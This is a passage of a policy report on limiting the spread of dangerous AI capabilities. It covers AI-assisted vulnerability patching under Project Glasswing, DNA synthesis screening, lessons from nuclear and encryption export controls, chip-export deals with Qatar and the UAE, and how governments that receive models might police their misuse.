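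For cybersecurity, Toner suggests training the operators of power grids and other infrastructure, building new defensive tools with the best available models, and planning how a whole economy would recover from a major attack. When Tse and colleagues assess the risk of publishing a model's weights, they consider society's resilience along with the model's abilities, its likely users and where people will run it. Under that approach, better defences could make it acceptable to publish a model that is too dangerous to publish today.

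Anthropic has tried to use such a period with Project Glasswing, which first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in roughly the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. In June, Anthropic set out to add about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

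Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic expected many more fixes soon, since most of the reports were recent.

By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all kinds across 680 projects, and maintainers had fixed 629 of them, or about 12%. Its models had found almost 38,000 possible flaws, according to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), and most were still waiting for someone to check or report them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, and some may be false alarms, so the 12% somewhat understates the maintainers' progress. Users are less protected than the figure suggests,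 because a fix does nothing until they install it. Landolt and colleagues use an industry average of about 63 days for that stage.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's dashboard, which counted 421 fixes in the autumn, with its detailed ledger, which listed 202. At least 18 flaws had been fixed before Anthropic reported them. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, and still considers AI very useful for finding vulnerabilities. The comparison suggests that counts of serious flaws found by Mythos Preview overstate how much danger the project has removed.

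Companies that fix their own code can move faster. Anthropic reports that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The value of a head start therefore depends heavily on who receives it. Mozilla could find a flaw, fix it and send the update to its own users. A volunteer who maintains a library in their spare time may need money or another programmer more than early access to a model.

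GLM-5.3 can work backwards from a fix to an exploit, so when a head start produces hundreds of fixes, each one also gives hostile agencies a clue. Users who install updates promptly become safer, including those in countries that had no part in the project, but users who wait several months may be in more danger than before.

In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives reports of flaws found with AI, checks them and passes the most urgent to the organisations that can act on them. Commey notes that the announcement did not say how many flaws those organisations had fixed. Commey would tie defender-first access to results such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than to a date. That would show whether the period was improving defences, though the adversary could get a substitute model before defenders reached the target.

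### Closing a gap in DNA screening

A successful head start in biology involved far fewer defenders. Companies that make custom DNA can screen orders for sequences linked to dangerous proteins or pathogens. Scientists at Microsoft asked whether AI tools for designing proteins could disguise such a sequence. They worked discreetly for ten months and sent a software fix to DNA companies around the world before publishing their findings in October 2025, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*.

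The scientists worked with four DNA companies to test and improve the screening software. Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* describes how the improved software could flag dangerous proteins even after AI tools had altered their sequences. The defenders had to update only a few programs and reach a small industry, while Project Glasswing has to reach hundreds of software projects and, through them, millions of users.

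Screening only works where companies do it. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in January by Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would require the Commerce Department to write rules on the security of DNA synthesis. Such rules would make it harder for a lone attacker to order DNA, but a state weapons programme with its own synthesis equipment wouldn't need to order it. Against a state programme, Toner's other suggestions matter more: faster detection of outbreaks, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines and treatments that work against many pathogens.

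Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will be enough. If several new dangers arrive at once, or power companies can't change their systems in time, attackers could do great damage before the defences are ready. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience as uneven and largely untested. Still, a vaccine stockpile or a repaired water system protects people whichever model an attacker uses and wherever the model came from.

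### Whether restriction hides what people do

Another objection to withholding models is that people who lose access turn to sources that are harder to monitor. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative can displace risk instead of reducing it. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects more unauthorised use, deeper dependence on foreign cloud companies, and a shift to suppliers outside Western rules. For many poorer countries that can't train their own models, downloaded weights are one of the few ways to run AI without sending data abroad.

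Gomes supports the argument with several facts, none of which measures displacement directly. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which shows that people evade chip controls but not what happens when a company withholds weights. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that their employees used public AI tools against company rules, but office workers using popular services are a poor guide to how governments behave. Gomes also notes that Hugging Face hosted over two million public models by 2025, but that number grew mostly without restrictions on publication. To show displacement, someone would have to compare how much use a supplier could see before and after a restriction, and determine how much use stopped altogether.

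CopyCop, the network of fake news sites, came closer to what Gomes has in mind when it switched from OpenAI's models to its own copies of Llama 3. But it could only switch because Meta had published the weights. If every adequate model had been available only through a provider, CopyCop would have had to find another provider or write more of its articles by hand. Displacement, like delay in Commey's model, depends on how soon the user can find an adequate substitute.

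Publishing weights also makes use harder to monitor, so the fear of hidden use is a better argument for giving more foreign customers access to monitored hosted models than for publishing the strongest weights. Gomes partly accepts this, and expects restrictions to push fewer people into hidden use if governments also subsidise access to monitored cloud services. A health ministry might well accept such a subsidy, but an intelligence agency planning an attack would not, and Gomes concedes that some users will always try to avoid supervision.

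Gomes would prefer to combine open weights with controls built into the chips that run them. These chips could keep a tamper-resistant record of large training runs and periodically confirm that their owners were following agreed rules. For years the controls would not cover every chip, because the chips already in use lack these features and would keep running. Gomes also worries that governments could use the controls to shut down research or business they dislike, and so wants any shutdown to require approval from several parties.

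Gomes does not oppose every restriction and accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially for extreme capabilities. Withholding a model from a state that has no adequate substitute can delay that state, even if the refusal makes it more secretive.

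## What nuclear and encryption controls showed about limiting supply

Governments have tried before to delay other states by limiting supply. Since 1975, the main nuclear exporters have jointly restricted sales of the equipment used to make bomb material. For about fifty years, the United States also restricted exports of encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The nuclear controls are still in force, but the United States dropped most of its encryption controls in 2000.

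### How nuclear suppliers work together

The hardest step in building a nuclear weapon is making the explosive material, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) explain in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. A state can make it by separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, which is called reprocessing, or by enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235. The usual machine for enrichment is the gas centrifuge, a cylinder that spins uranium gas at about the speed of sound.

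In the 1950s, a country that wanted nuclear technology could choose among competing suppliers. Gheorghe, a political scientist who reconstructed the nuclear trade from twenty archives, gives India as an example. In July 1955, India's nuclear chief, Homi Bhabha, accepted an invitation to Moscow just as Washington was arranging a research reactor near Bombay. India eventually got better financing, better technology and looser conditions from the United States than Moscow would have given. In May 1974, it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian reactor and reprocessing technology from the United States.

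The United States and the Soviet Union responded by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. Its members write the same guidelines into their own export rules, so a buyer can't get easier terms from another member. They share information about sales, and according to Gheorghe a single member's objection can stop a sale. They still sell reactors, but refrain from selling enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that have none. Buyers must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and since the early 1990s inspections have had to cover all of a buyer's nuclear sites, including those it built itself. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023) also list a promise between governments covering non-explosive use and resale.

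South Korea was one of the first countries to face these restrictions. It began seeking a nuclear option after President Nixon decided to reduce the American military presence abroad, and it approached France for a reprocessing plant and Canada for reactors. Washington persuaded France to withdraw in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless the French deal ended. Seoul started to back down in January 1976. But Washington had also threatened South Korea directly, saying it would cut funding for reactors the country had already bought and end all nuclear trade. The case is therefore evidence for pressuring recipients as much as for controlling supply.

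Gheorghe counts ten states that have built nuclear weapons: seven by 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one since. The timing fits the theory that the suppliers' agreement caused the slowdown, but it also fits other explanations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and several of the states with the strongest motives already had the bomb by 1974.

### Kemp's case against relying on supply controls

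The best-known challenge to these controls is Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), published in *International Security*. Kemp, a former adviser at the US State Department, examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. The paper concludes that nearly all states could now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or controlled parts.

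Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment plants did so without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) puts the number that managed it with minimal staff and technology at 14. According to a passage from Kemp's article that Milan (2025) reproduces in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, such a plant would need a handful of engineers, a few dozen technicians, a space the size of a school cafeteria and one diesel generator. It could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year and might cost as little as $20 million.

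Most countries that could build a nuclear bomb have chosen not to. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but did not build weapons. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp suggests that such states value their economic and security ties more than an arsenal they don't need. Kemp therefore wants governments to address the reasons states seek weapons, mainly security threats and status. Kemp would still keep the controls, because they force a state to solve technical problems alone and make high-performance machines harder to build.

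Italy and Sweden also have strong engineering industries, so their success is weak evidence about what a poorer state could do. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* takes the opposite view about the states that cause most concern, saying that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and depended on illicit purchases. Iraq spent many billions of dollars from 1981 to 1991 and failed with several enrichment methods, including centrifuges. Its failure is consistent with Kemp's view that its own institutions may have held it back, but also with the argument for supply controls, that it lacked proven technology.

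### Evidence that foreign help matters

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009), a statistical study of the years 1945 to 2000, offers stronger support for supply controls. It records which countries received "sensitive assistance", meaning weapon designs, large amounts of bomb material, or help building enrichment or reprocessing plants, but not reactor sales. It then estimates how this assistance changed a country's chance of acquiring the bomb in a given year, after allowing for factors such as wealth, military rivals and nuclear-armed allies.

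| Factor | Effect among all countries | Effect among countries with a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive assistance | 8.1 times the chance | 4.4 times the chance |
| Industry above a set threshold | 31 times the chance | 26 times the chance |

The second column is the better test, because determined states try harder to get help and would be more likely to succeed anyway, but it covers only 18 countries. The standard error Kroenig reports gives a plausible range of about 1.1 to 17 times for the effect of assistance. Assistance probably helped, but the data are too imprecise to show by how much.

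Four of the twelve states that Kroenig lists as recipients of assistance acquired a bomb. China, Israel and Pakistan had one by 2000, and North Korea tested one in 2006. The other eight included Japan, Brazil and Algeria. Six of the nine states that had acquired the bomb by 2000 did so without any assistance that met Kroenig's definition.

Kroenig's finding on industry partly supports Kemp. If a country's own industrial base matters more than foreign help, supply controls weaken as industry spreads. American officials were already considering the role of industrial capacity in 1960. Documents published by the National Security Archive include an estimate that a non-industrial country such as Cuba or Egypt would need about eight years to build a centrifuge plant with help from a more advanced country.

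### How the Khan network got around the suppliers

In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs home from his job at a Dutch company that served a European enrichment consortium. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its own weapons. According to Kroenig, Pakistan passed sensitive technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea from 1987 to 2002 with Khan's help.

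The suppliers' rules did not bind Pakistan because it had never joined the group. Khan's network could buy parts from companies in several countries, and a workshop in Malaysia made components for Libya. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* reports that Libya later told the IAEA it had first bought centrifuges and parts in 1997, enough for at least 220 machines. Pakistani officials said Khan had acted alone, but Gheorghe notes that experts doubt this because the government had its own interest in exporting centrifuges.

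Khan's sales show how a recipient can become a supplier. Technology from a single theft in the Netherlands eventually reached four countries. Gheorghe still sees the network as evidence that the suppliers' group worked, because Iran and North Korea had to go outside it and few other buyers dared to. Any government that dealt with Pakistan risked American pressure and a reputation for black-market trade.

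Libya received enrichment equipment and a weapon design from abroad, but it still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme. This counts against the view that foreign help is decisive. Kemp says Libya's own institutions held it back.

### Agreements with North Korea, Libya and Iran

When supply controls failed or looked likely to fail, governments sometimes negotiated with the recipient. The 1994 Agreed Framework froze North Korea's plutonium programme at Yongbyon. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and, with its partners, two reactors less suited to making bomb material. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon and sealed about 8,000 used fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for several bombs.

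The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002, the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, which the inspectors at the frozen plutonium sites could not detect. Pakistani technology had given North Korea this second route to the bomb during the freeze. Washington and its partners stopped the oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Washington and its partners never finished the reactors they had promised.

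Libya gave up far more. In October 2003, while Libya was in secret talks with Britain and the United States, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts there. That December, Muammar Gaddafi renounced nuclear and chemical weapons. American and British teams flew out the most sensitive equipment and the weapon design, and IAEA inspectors checked what Libya had declared. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004.

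Libya did not restart its nuclear programme, so the nuclear part of the agreement achieved its aim. But in 2011 NATO countries bombed Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him. The next government that considers a similar offer will know what happened to him. Even before his death, North Korea's foreign ministry had called Libya's disarmament a trick to make the country easier to invade.

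The 2015 deal left Iran with a smaller nuclear programme. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100, limited enrichment to 3.67% (far below weapons grade), and shipped out most of its enriched uranium. In return, other governments lifted many sanctions. IAEA inspectors monitored enrichment sites continuously and could follow centrifuge production. Supply controls remained part of the deal. European Union rules required companies to get permission before selling listed goods to Iran.

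Jenkins had questioned during the talks whether deep cuts in centrifuges were worth insisting on if Iran could always rebuild them. The cuts did lengthen the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year by American officials' estimates. The United States left the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the programme again in February 2026.

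The deal also affected states that had not signed it. Concessions to one difficult recipient can lead cooperative ones to ask for the same. The United Arab Emirates had promised the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, but Gheorghe reports that it no longer felt bound by that promise once Iran had kept its right to enrich.

### Why the United States relaxed its encryption controls

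The US government originally treated encryption as a munition, so each foreign sale needed its own licence. It also tried to control research. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA) unofficially warned that a conference talk by Stanford researchers could break export law. The talk went ahead.

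Controls on products worked much better. Although Diffie and Landau opposed the policy and worked for a computer company, Sun Microsystems, they conclude in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005) that it succeeded for forty of its fifty years. American companies dominated the world market and earned more than half their revenue abroad. Making one version with strong encryption for Americans and another with weak encryption for foreigners was expensive, so many companies sold the weak version to everyone.

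A 1992 agreement shows how weak exported encryption could be. It sped up export approval for products whose keys had no more than 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 2^16, or about 65,000, times as many possibilities, and breaking it by the same method would have taken more than 5,000 years.

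Even 40-bit encryption would have hindered the NSA if enough people had used it, because the agency had to decide in a fraction of a second whether a message was worth recording. The controls helped the agency mainly by keeping encryption rare. A foreign government that wanted strong encryption could write its own or buy it elsewhere, while ordinary users generally accepted whatever came with their software.

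Publication made encryption controls harder to enforce. Philip Zimmermann wrote a free email encryption program called PGP with keys far longer than the rules allowed, and it spread abroad. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before dropping the case. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface scanners could easily read, and the government did not challenge the publication.

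Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued, claiming a free-speech right to publish encryption code online. He won in a district court and before an appeals panel. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government changed its rules and had the case declared moot. The Supreme Court has therefore never decided whether the federal government can require a licence to publish such code, which leaves less settled law for a dispute over model weights than people sometimes assume.

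Online commerce greatly increased the commercial cost of the controls. Customers wanted 128-bit keys, and European and Asian companies were ready to sell them. Programmers abroad could also add strong encryption to open-source software themselves. In 1999, a bill to loosen the controls passed five House committees, and the Clinton administration announced that it would change the rules itself. Reports that the United States was spying on European communications had made European governments less willing to help it restrict encryption.

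The rules of January 2000 let companies export most mass-market products after a single government review. Publishers of open-source code only had to notify the government. The rules kept tighter controls on sales to foreign governments and sales of equipment for large communications networks. In June, the European Union ended controls on exports to its close partners, and the United States did the same in July. The change survived the attacks of September 2001, after which one senator proposed new controls but dropped the idea within weeks.

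### Which lesson fits weights and which fits chips

Nobody can recall published weights or published encryption code, and foreign developers offer substitutes for both. Unpublished weights are easier to protect than encryption was. A good mathematician could rebuild an encryption method from a research paper, but nobody can rebuild Kimi K3 without a very expensive training run. A publisher also couldn't print the model to get around the rules, as MIT Press did with PGP, because its compressed weights would fill more than 900 million pages at 3,000 characters a page.

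R Street Institute's *Model Panic* uses the history of open-source software to argue that restricting one model doesn't contain its capabilities. It cites two security companies, Vidoc and Aisle, that used older open-weight models to get results comparable to Mythos Preview's on the same software. But Anthropic had already reported serious flaws in that software, and searching it after those reports is easier than finding the first flaws. The results therefore don't show that the older models could replace Mythos Preview.

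Encryption and AI also differ in what happens when controls fail. Strong encryption mostly protects its users, and the main drawback of releasing it was that police and spies could read fewer messages. A model that writes working attack code can protect its users too, but it can also directly harm people who never used it. The success of relaxed encryption rules is therefore poor evidence that publishing every model would turn out well.

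Chips are more like nuclear equipment because customs officers can seize them and inspectors can count them. They are also far harder to make than a basic centrifuge, so Kemp's argument doesn't yet apply to most states that want leading chips. Gomes proposes an international body that would do for AI computing some of what the IAEA does for nuclear energy. Such a body could check large data centres, but it couldn't count copies of a model. Copying Qwen leaves the original file unchanged, unlike stealing uranium, which reduces the stock.

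The scale of the AI chip trade makes supply harder to limit, though. Gheorghe's records cover 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants worldwide over 75 years, while smugglers alone have probably taken hundreds of thousands of AI chips into China. Nuclear suppliers could refuse nearly all sales of enrichment plants because few customers had an ordinary use for one, whereas hospitals, banks and universities all have ordinary uses for AI chips.

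Kemp's argument applies best to the chips needed to run a model. The basic centrifuge has hardly changed since the 1960s, but states have become better at manufacturing, so controls that once stopped them from building it no longer do. Falling computing costs weaken limits on running a model in the same way, but they weaken limits on frontier training less.

Any agreement among AI suppliers would depend on the United States and China. Gheorghe finds that the nuclear suppliers' group formed after relations between the superpowers had improved, and that rivalry among China, Russia and the United States was already weakening it by 2019. An AI group would start under worse conditions. To control model weights, it would also have to include nearly every supplier. Khan needed 15 years to supply three countries, and his customers risked sanctions if they were discovered. A laboratory outside the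 agreement could supply weights to every government in an afternoon, and the United States would not know which ones to threaten with sanctions.

Neither kind of control can do much about a state that already has a published model and a few dozen chips. Inspectors would struggle to find such an installation because three servers fit in an ordinary office and look the same whether they are translating tax forms or searching for a way into a power company's network.

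## What engagement with recipient governments can add

The government of the country where those three servers are located has the best chance of finding them. Its police can search the office, its regulators can require data centres to identify their customers, and its prosecutors can charge someone who uses a model to rob a bank. It also commands the army and spy agencies that might be running the model. Once the weights are on local servers, neither Moonshot nor the US Commerce Department can do any of this.

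The US government lacked these powers against REvil, a Russian-speaking gang that encrypted companies' files and demanded ransoms. In January 2022, Russia's FSB arrested 14 suspected members and said it had acted at the request of the United States. Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the cooperation ended. If a similar gang used a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 today, the Russian government could still arrest its members if it chose to.

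A recipient government can also regulate what people connect to a model. The Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster, cited in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, says much of the danger comes from the "harness", the software that gives a model access to files and tools. A regulator could make banks and power companies limit which files and tools their AI agents can use. Such a rule would prevent accidents and careless use, but an attacker would build a harness without the limits.

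Other governments have several ways to persuade a recipient to use its powers.

| Instrument | Request | Offer | Check | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and data-centre deals | Guard the chips, screen customers | Advanced chips | Monitoring by the supplier | Allies, non-aligned states |
| Domestic law | Punish misuse, screen DNA orders | Training, software, evidence | Published laws, prosecutions, test orders | Allies, non-aligned states, sometimes adversaries |
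| Cyber-defence help | Open networks to foreign experts | Experts, tools, warnings | Results on the network | Allies, non-aligned states |
| Incident channels | Report and explain attacks | The same in return | Comparison with other evidence | All three |
| Military limits | Keep humans in charge, spare some targets | The same restraint | Very little, except visible attacks | All three on paper |
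| Sanctions and deterrence | Stop attacks or smuggling | Relief, or no punishment | Investigation afterwards | Adversaries, middlemen |

### Chips in exchange for security

Washington has put most of its effort into chip deals. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) lists leverage for deals between countries as one of the rule's three aims. The administration dropped the rule and negotiated country by country instead. In July 2026, the head of BIS told Congress that the administration no longer planned a replacement, according to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (Morgan Lewis, 2026).

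The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes the newest agreement, which is with Qatar. It uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", because a presidential order has replaced the term "AI" in official documents. Commerce will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. In return, the deal sets requirements for physical security, remote access and customer identity checks, and BIS will monitor compliance.

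These terms are fairly easy to enforce while chips are still arriving, because Washington can hold back the next shipment. Two-thirds of the chips would also stay with American operators, whom Washington can punish at home. The announcement includes no limits on what Qatar's own police or army may do with a model. QAI's share alone could hold more than 4,000 copies of Kimi K3, at 24 chips a copy.

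The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has a longer but less encouraging record. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42, the Emirati state-run AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), only a first batch had reached G42 when Washington changed the terms eight months later.

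From July 10, 2026, the UAE government and listed companies could receive advanced chips without a licence. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the companies included G42, its affiliate Core42, Amazon, Apple and xAI. The 2025 conditions were attached to the licences, so they no longer applied to these buyers. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. By contrast, BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion of American technology, its support in the war with Iran and its promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centres.

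Morgan Lewis reads the change more narrowly than Just Security does. Companies not on the list still need licences, and the government's exemption does not cover its contractors or state-owned corporations. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) requires two Emirati companies to "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027 or apply again, but does not define the phrase. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with Emirati authorities.

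Just Security warned that the July rule removed limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres. The November rule on rented chips seems to have restored much of that protection. BIS placed the new restriction among its end-user rules, which the July exemption does not override, so a listed Emirati data centre needs a licence to sell a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies. Washington gave up a negotiated condition in July and imposed a similar one by regulation in November, without needing Abu Dhabi's agreement.

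The UAE case is decent evidence that a recipient will accept security conditions to get chips. It is poor evidence that a supplier will insist on them, because Washington also wanted other things from Abu Dhabi, including investment and wartime support. Just Security also notes that the 2025 approvals came after the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of Donald Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. The timing makes the security reasoning harder for outsiders to trust, though it doesn't prove that the approvals were given in exchange for the purchase.

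War has made the offer less valuable. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, and Amazon's servers there went offline in early March and were still down in July. Just Security calculates that a six-month construction delay, 10% higher building costs and war insurance would probably push returns in the UAE below those in the United States. Gulf governments have less reason to accept conditions on what goes into a data centre if they can't build it safely.

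### The American AI Exports Program

Qatar negotiated its own deal, but the Commerce Department has assembled a list of packages for other buyers. Under the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, groups of companies offer foreign customers hardware, data services, models, security and applications as a complete package. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) reports 78 applications to join the program. In November, Commerce chose 33 groups, led by 19 companies, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026).

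American diplomats will present the packages as a menu. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that chosen groups get faster export reviews and priority referrals for government financing. The program's conditions mostly concern the sellers. In *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), the International Trade Administration expects at least 51% American content in the hardware and bars members and open-weight models from "countries of concern", such as China. Each group must also describe how it will secure the systems it sells. A package might therefore be well protected against theft even if the buyer's government promises nothing about how its agencies will use it.

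*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urges the administration to use the program as economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. This matters for safety too, because if Microsoft would have sold a ministry the same service without help, Washington can ask for little in return. CNAS (2025) recommended concentrating public money on "swing markets", countries that matter strategically but where private companies may underinvest. A subsidy there would give the buyer something it couldn't otherwise get, and so a reason to accept conditions.

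A second phase, for single deals with named buyers, opened to applications on November 30. A promise to report attacks or screen DNA orders would be easier to add to one of these deals than to a standing menu. But participants in the June workshop behind the memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance doubted that the US government had the staff and planning for a complicated strategy. Philanthropic organisations have already begun brokering agreements between American laboratories and poorer countries. These agreements may be quicker but give Washington no obvious say over the terms.

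### Laws against misuse

A recipient country's laws apply to people there who never bought an American chip. A supplier state can ask the recipient to punish AI-assisted hacking, make data centres check large customers and require DNA companies to screen orders. In return, the supplier can offer training, screening software and evidence for prosecutors. The November rule already depends on similar cooperation, because an exporter can't find out who rents computing power in São Paulo without reliable records there.

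Two agreements give such requests a legal basis. Parties to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime must outlaw hacking and help one another obtain electronic evidence, though neither Russia nor China has joined. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, requires every state to have laws that stop private groups from acquiring biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A DNA screening law would fit that duty well, and American diplomats could argue more convincingly for such a law if the United States had enacted the Cotton–Klobuchar bill.

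Outsiders can check some of this without access to government facilities. They can read the laws, count prosecutions and place a test order for a harmless DNA sequence that good screening software should flag. Even hostile governments may enforce such laws, since the Russian and Chinese governments don't want private citizens making pathogens either. If the person who broke into South Korean financial companies lives in Guangdong, as the CV suggests, any arrest will depend on Chinese police.

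The obvious weakness of engaging recipient governments is that they rarely prosecute their own spies. Engagement can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. HRF reports that Cambodia, which systematically punishes dissent, launched a China-backed police system in Phnom Penh with 487 AI-equipped cameras. Asking such a government to watch for dangerous uses of AI could give it a respectable reason to read its opponents' prompts.

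### Help with defence and a number to call

Cyber-defence assistance requires less of the recipient. It lets foreign specialists examine its networks and shares what they find, and both sides can see whether the intruder has gone. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the AI-run campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses. A poor country could therefore remove much of the danger with ordinary repairs, which cost far less than a frontier model.

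Albania received this kind of help after Iranian state hackers attacked its government systems in 2022. It cut diplomatic relations with Iran that September, and a team from US Cyber Command spent about three months searching Albanian networks for the intruders. Such help suits allies and many non-aligned states. Iran would not admit such a team, but its cooperation isn't needed, because protecting Albanian networks makes Iranian hacking less useful whatever AI model the hackers have downloaded.

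Even adversaries can use an incident channel, like the one that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026. It may be most useful for preventing mistakes. An anxious government might have mistaken the South Korean breaches, which were carried out with a Chinese tool and model, for a state attack. A call to Beijing could help investigators determine whether the attacker was a criminal or an army unit, if Beijing answered honestly. South Korea could compare the answer with CrowdStrike's records.

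### Promises about military use

In agreements on military AI, states usually accept restraint in return for restraint from others. More than 50 states have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI that the United States launched in 2023, but it isn't legally binding and has no inspectors. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement gives outsiders a way to find out which AI model an officer consulted.

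Governments can check a promise about targets more easily than a promise about which AI models an army uses. A regional power failure is obvious even if the army hides that it used Qwen to plan the attack. A useful agreement might therefore put hospitals, water systems and power grids off limits, whatever tools the attacker uses. Investigators would still have to identify the attacker, which can take months, but they wouldn't have to search military servers for model weights.

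The closest precedent is the agreement that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in September 2015, while the United States was preparing sanctions. Each promised that his government would not hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. The security company FireEye later found far fewer intrusions by Chinese groups, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, so the agreement can't explain all of it. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of violating the agreement. Much of the evidence came from victims' networks, so the United States could partly monitor compliance without inspecting Chinese computers.

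### Threats

Punishment has a poor record of deterring states already under heavy sanctions. Two days after Albania cut relations with Iran, the US Treasury sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry for a cyberattack on Albania. At about the same time, Albania reported another attack, on its border police systems. Iran may have held back from something worse, but nobody outside its government can tell.

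A threat has more force against a trading country that handles other people's chips. In its November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new chip licences or a lower export status. It can also blacklist individual companies. Malaysia exports a great deal to the United States and wants data centres, so it has much more to lose than Iran. It is too early to know whether the rule will lead Malaysian officials to inspect more warehouses.

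Deterrence has one advantage with downloaded models, because a government that threatens to retaliate for a blackout has to prove who caused it but not which model they used.

### The states least likely to agree

These cases partly support the main objection to engagement, that the most worrying states have the least reason to agree and can easily hide what they do. The countries that accepted chip conditions wanted American chips and were already American partners. Iran and North Korea have made no similar agreement over AI. Under the nuclear agreements with them, inspectors could monitor buildings and fuel, but a copied model leaves neither to inspect.

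The objection is weaker where the harm is visible or where the recipient government also dislikes it. Russia arrested members of REvil although it was an adversary, and China agreed to a limit on commercial theft. Both arrangements failed when relations worsened or incentives changed, but the first produced six weeks of cooperation and the second perhaps a few quieter years. That is more than one would expect if the objection held strictly.

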